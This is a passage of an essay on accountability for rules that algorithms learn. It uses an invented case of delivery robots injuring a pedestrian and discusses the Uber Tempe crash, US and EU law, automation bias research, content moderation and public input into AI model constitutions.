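Blame can also fall mainly on whoever was closest to the accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It also found that the software wasn't designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and that Arizona's oversight was insufficient.

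The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had limited control. The term only partly fits the driver in Tempe, who could have braked. It would fit much better if the city blamed the injury outside the hall on a remote worker who was watching 50 robots at once.

### Thermometers and lawmakers

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that American administrative law can accommodate rules made by machine learning, although it assumes that people make rules. They give the simple example of Los Angeles, where a program already controlled the traffic lights. Each red light was a rule for drivers, and no official could really explain why a light changed when it did.

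Coglianese and Lehr first ask whether the law allows rulemaking to be delegated to a program. Congress can give an agency power to make rules only if it also supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the "public interest". A program can't run without an objective precise enough to calculate, so they conclude that delegating to one should easily pass this test.

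Courts dislike delegation to private companies, which have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr reply that a program works only toward the goals officials set, and that officials can reject its rules, change its settings or "pull the plug". They compare it to a measuring tool. An agency that uses a thermometer to decide how to store fish hasn't delegated its power to the thermometer. In one case, a court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company's measurements of local radio markets when it applied limits on station ownership.

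The thermometer comparison fits only part of what the crossing program did. A thermometer measures how warm the fish is, but someone else decides how warm is too warm. The program both estimated the risk and picked the cut-off of five pedestrians an hour. Picking the cut-off counts as measurement only if the official's objective had already settled which cut-off was best. Even a precise objective gives Congress little control if a junior official wrote it. Coglianese and Lehr recognise this problem and suggest that courts might examine a program more closely if low-level staff specified its objective.

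They also concede that officials may be unable to check a fast program's rules before they take effect, although officials could still change or disable the program afterwards. That would protect later pedestrians but wouldn't help the woman outside the hall.

Later Supreme Court decisions have helped one part of Coglianese and Lehr's argument and weakened another. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the intelligible-principle test and allowed the commission to rely on a private body's financial projections, because the commission made the final decision. But Coglianese and Lehr had also relied on Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which the Court ended in *Loper Bright* (2024). If a statute tells "the Secretary" to set a standard, judges now decide for themselves whether the Secretary may leave the choice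 to a computer program.

### Reasons a court would accept

Their second question is whether an agency that uses such a program can give adequate reasons. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can meet this test by disclosing the program's objective, method and data, without showing cause and effect as a traditional study would. Courts usually defer to agencies on complicated models, and Coglianese and Lehr (2019) later argued that explaining a program's purpose, design and basic functioning can be enough.

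*Loper Bright* didn't directly change this. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, explain that courts review an agency's policy reasons under a separate doctrine. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that this review should remain highly deferential, so that judges don't replace experts' policy judgments with their own.

But deference assumes that an agency did some thinking. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the law probably requires substantial human involvement, because agencies must consider the evidence and respond to significant public comments. They give the example of the US DOGE Service, which proposed in 2025 to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. Its plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

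Ascher and Lewis don't know what happened to the proposal, and they accept that real agencies may involve people much more. Still, agencies have begun to use AI to analyze comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule.

A court can review an agency's use of AI to write rules only if somebody knows to sue. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and that AI-written text can pass undetected. So a person with a good legal objection may be unable to find out which rules it applies to.

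An agency that changes a requirement weekly may also have to repeat the rulemaking process each time. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that an agency must change a regulation through the same process it used to make it. Coglianese and Lehr say in a footnote that this applies even if an agency merely reruns its program on new data and gets a different requirement, unless it can claim a "good cause" exemption. An agency could instead adopt a single rule stating that the program will set the requirement continuously, but they think this might conflict with the duties to give reasons and be transparent.

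These laws bind federal agencies, so a city's crossing rule would fall under state and local law. A judge could still ask whether anyone had considered that the pedestrian counts might be out of date.

### What European law requires by December 2026

In the European Union, the injured woman would probably have a better chance of getting compensation than of getting an explanation.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including logs and oversight by people who can notice when they are relying on the system too much. The category includes safety components used in managing road traffic, so it might cover the city's program. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), they now apply to most stand-alone systems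 from December 2027, and to systems intended for public authorities from August 2030.

Even then, the Act's right to an explanation won't help her much. It covers decisions about individuals and excludes traffic systems and other critical infrastructure. The robot is probably machinery, and the July amendment moved most of the relevant duties for AI in machinery to a separate regulation.

Compensation is more promising. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for physical harm to people even if it was not at fault, though not for money the agent loses. The directive treats software as a product and takes account of what a product learns after it is sold. The woman would have to show that the robot was defective and that the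 defect caused her injury, but not that anybody was careless. She could use the new rules only if the robot came onto the market after 9 December.

The manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, so the wording of the learned norm matters. The city's rule only permitted robots to roll through, so the defence would probably fail. If the program had required them to keep moving to prevent queues, the defence might succeed.

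Her claim against the city would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have renewed calls for such a law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing it back.

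Another part of the EU's rules shows how to assign responsibility before an accident. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. A city could assign the same responsibilities in a one-page document. In the invented case, a named person would then have been responsible for checking that the pedestrian counts were current.

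### When decisions harden into rules

Nobody in the invented case hid the crossing rule, but on social media, individual decisions can turn into rules that no one publishes. Elkin-Koren and Perel describe how this happens in *Beyond Compliance*. People first label some posts as acceptable and others as prohibited. A program learns to tell them apart and blocks new posts that resemble the prohibited ones. The platform then feeds the blocked posts back into the program as further examples, which makes it more likely to block similar posts. In effect, the program helps determine which posts are prohibited, rather than only enforcing a rule that people made.

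A rule learned from feedback can contradict the published rules. In October 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's photographs of breast cancer symptoms, although its rules allowed nudity to raise awareness of the disease. The Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, selected the case, and Facebook, Instagram's owner, then restored the post. The board criticised the lack of human oversight. The case shows that a user could obey the published rule and still break the one the program was applying, though it doesn't show that feedback caused the mistake.

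An appeal can correct a decision without correcting the rule behind it. Suppose a program wrongly removes 10,000 posts about breast cancer, and 100 users appeal and win. If the platform counts the other 9,900 removals as correct when it retrains the program, 99% of these mistakes will be labeled as correct decisions in the training data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and to let them appeal to a process that isn't fully automated, but most people never appeal.

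Elkin-Koren and Perel propose building disagreement into the system through an independent "contesting algorithm", which could challenge removals on a large scale without relying on users to find time to complain. They would also separate the enforcement of public law from the platform's own moderation, because a single system currently makes the rule, applies it and carries out the decision. Someone would still have to choose the contesting algorithm's objective. If its designers trained it on the same 9,900 uncontested removals, it might repeat the mistake.

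### Safeguards at the church hall

The city could try several arrangements, which would have helped the woman outside the hall to very different degrees.

The city could begin by having people set the objective and certain rights that the program can't trade away. A limit of one injury per million crossings is an average, so the city could meet it even if one corner in a thousand were dangerous. The city could instead give every pedestrian a right not to face more than that risk at any single crossing. But if robots pass a corner 40 times a day, confirming from injuries alone that the corner meets the limit would take about 3 million passes without an injury, or roughly 205 years. A right that the city can check directly, such as "robots must slow to walking pace beside a parked vehicle", would protect people sooner.

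Ghoroghi, adapting a test from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, proposes that a rule should be hard to change when the worst harm that easy changes could cause, usually to people who take no part in the decision, exceeds the worst harm from being slow to change it. The lunch club's members had no part in the decision about their crossing, so the duty to stop there might well qualify.

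Below those fixed rules, the program could adjust numbers within a published range. A required wait of two to six seconds, for example, would have made the robot stop outside the hall. A range limits the damage from one bad update and lets residents know the loosest rule they might face. But the range itself can be badly chosen, and if the program settles on the loosest value at every crossing, that value is in effect a fixed rule.

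The record of each change should also include the reasons for it and a version history. A useful entry would contain the old and new rules, the dates of the data, the objective, the alternatives that scored nearly as well and the name of the person who approved the change. An investigator could then, in an afternoon, match the 90 days of data with the hall's closure and find out whether the robot was running that week's rule or the previous one. But the record wouldn't have prevented the injury. Chopra and Singh note that tracing an action isn't enough to make anyone accountable and isn't always necessary, since a hospital must answer for a leak of patients' records even if it can't trace the attacker.

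Expiry dates deal with rules that outlive their evidence. If the permission to roll through had lapsed after 30 days without new counts, it might have ended before the hall reopened. The danger is that renewal becomes automatic, because a city with 500 learned norms that each last a year has to review about ten a week. Colorado passed the first American "sunset" law in 1976, and more than 30 states followed within a few years, but several later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time. Expiry can also remove a protection. If the program had made robots wait longer outside a school and nobody renewed the rule, the pupils would be less safe. It would be better for the more cautious rule to apply whenever a learned norm lapses.

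People also need a way to contest a rule before it hurts them. A notice at the crossing with a telephone number might have been enough, since the club's organiser knew when the hall would reopen. The person who answers must be able to change the rule, because an official who can only cancel fines or apologise for accidents can't fix the problem. Letting people contest rules brings in facts that the log lacks, but it favours those with time and lawyers. Robot companies would probably object to strict rules more often than pensioners would object to loose ones.

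Finally, a body independent of the council and the operators could suspend a rule at once. That body needs a safe rule to fall back on. Ghoroghi similarly calls for a tested fallback for the program that checks commands in a building, since refusing a command without one could itself cause harm. For the robots, the obvious fallback is to stop everywhere.

Deciding when to suspend is harder. At the risk the official accepted, the city would expect about 1.2 injuries every 30 days. If two injuries in that time led to suspension, a rule that was working as intended would be suspended about a third of the time. If it took five injuries, false alarms would be rare, but a rule that had become twice as dangerous would be suspended only about 10% of the time. The body should therefore also use near misses, complaints and its own judgment.

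### When approval becomes a formality

All of this depends on people checking the program's work, and they may not check it well. The UAE says human legislators will approve every change its system proposes, but this protects people only if the legislators can spot bad changes.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored a simulated flight. All of them had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

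Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to rate, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

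Neither experiment was about making rules, and a council has more time than a pilot. But the students had reliable gauges to check, while a councillor may have only the program's summary. In the invented case, studying the proposal for longer might not have helped, because the proposal didn't mention the hall.

Requiring a person to check every output thoroughly may also defeat the purpose of automating. Matthias considers a program that diagnoses cancer in places with no pathologist, and notes that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. He warns that human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable, and argues that agencies should have to show their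 oversight works before relying on it.

One way to keep reviewers answerable for learned rules is to test them with planted mistakes. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into pictures of luggage to test whether staff notice. A city could slip flawed proposals in among the real ones and count how many its reviewers reject, as long as it made sure that no flawed proposal took effect. If they approved eight out of ten of the flawed proposals, their signatures on the real rules would be weak evidence that they had checked them.

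Reviewers could also study fewer proposals more carefully. Suppose three of 60 proposals are harmful. A reviewer who checks ten at random, and recognises every harmful one among them, has about a 43% chance of finding at least one. Starting with the proposals that remove a protection should improve those odds, and would have put the crossing rule among the first to be reviewed.

Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that officials working without AI also make well-documented errors. But a city that adds a weak human check to a program doesn't necessarily get the strengths of both, because the reviewer may trust the program while the developer counts on the reviewer to catch mistakes.

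### Asking the public

If people are to set the objective, somebody has to decide which people. Two AI companies have experimented with letting members of the public help write the rules for their language models.

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a new constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

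The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, so the public's input changed a real product, though only slightly. The researchers also had a lot of influence, since they removed some statements, merged others and rewrote the rest for training.

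In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. It compared their choices with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Their choices mostly matched the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. For example, it kept its restrictions on political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of large-scale persuasion. OpenAI explained these decisions publicly, which is a form of answering for them, but participants had no power to overrule the company.

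A city could use the same methods to decide how to weigh injuries against delays, but they would be much less likely to reveal that a church hall was about to reopen. If the lunch club had 60 members in a city of 500,000, a random sample of 1,000 residents would have about an 11% chance of including any of them.
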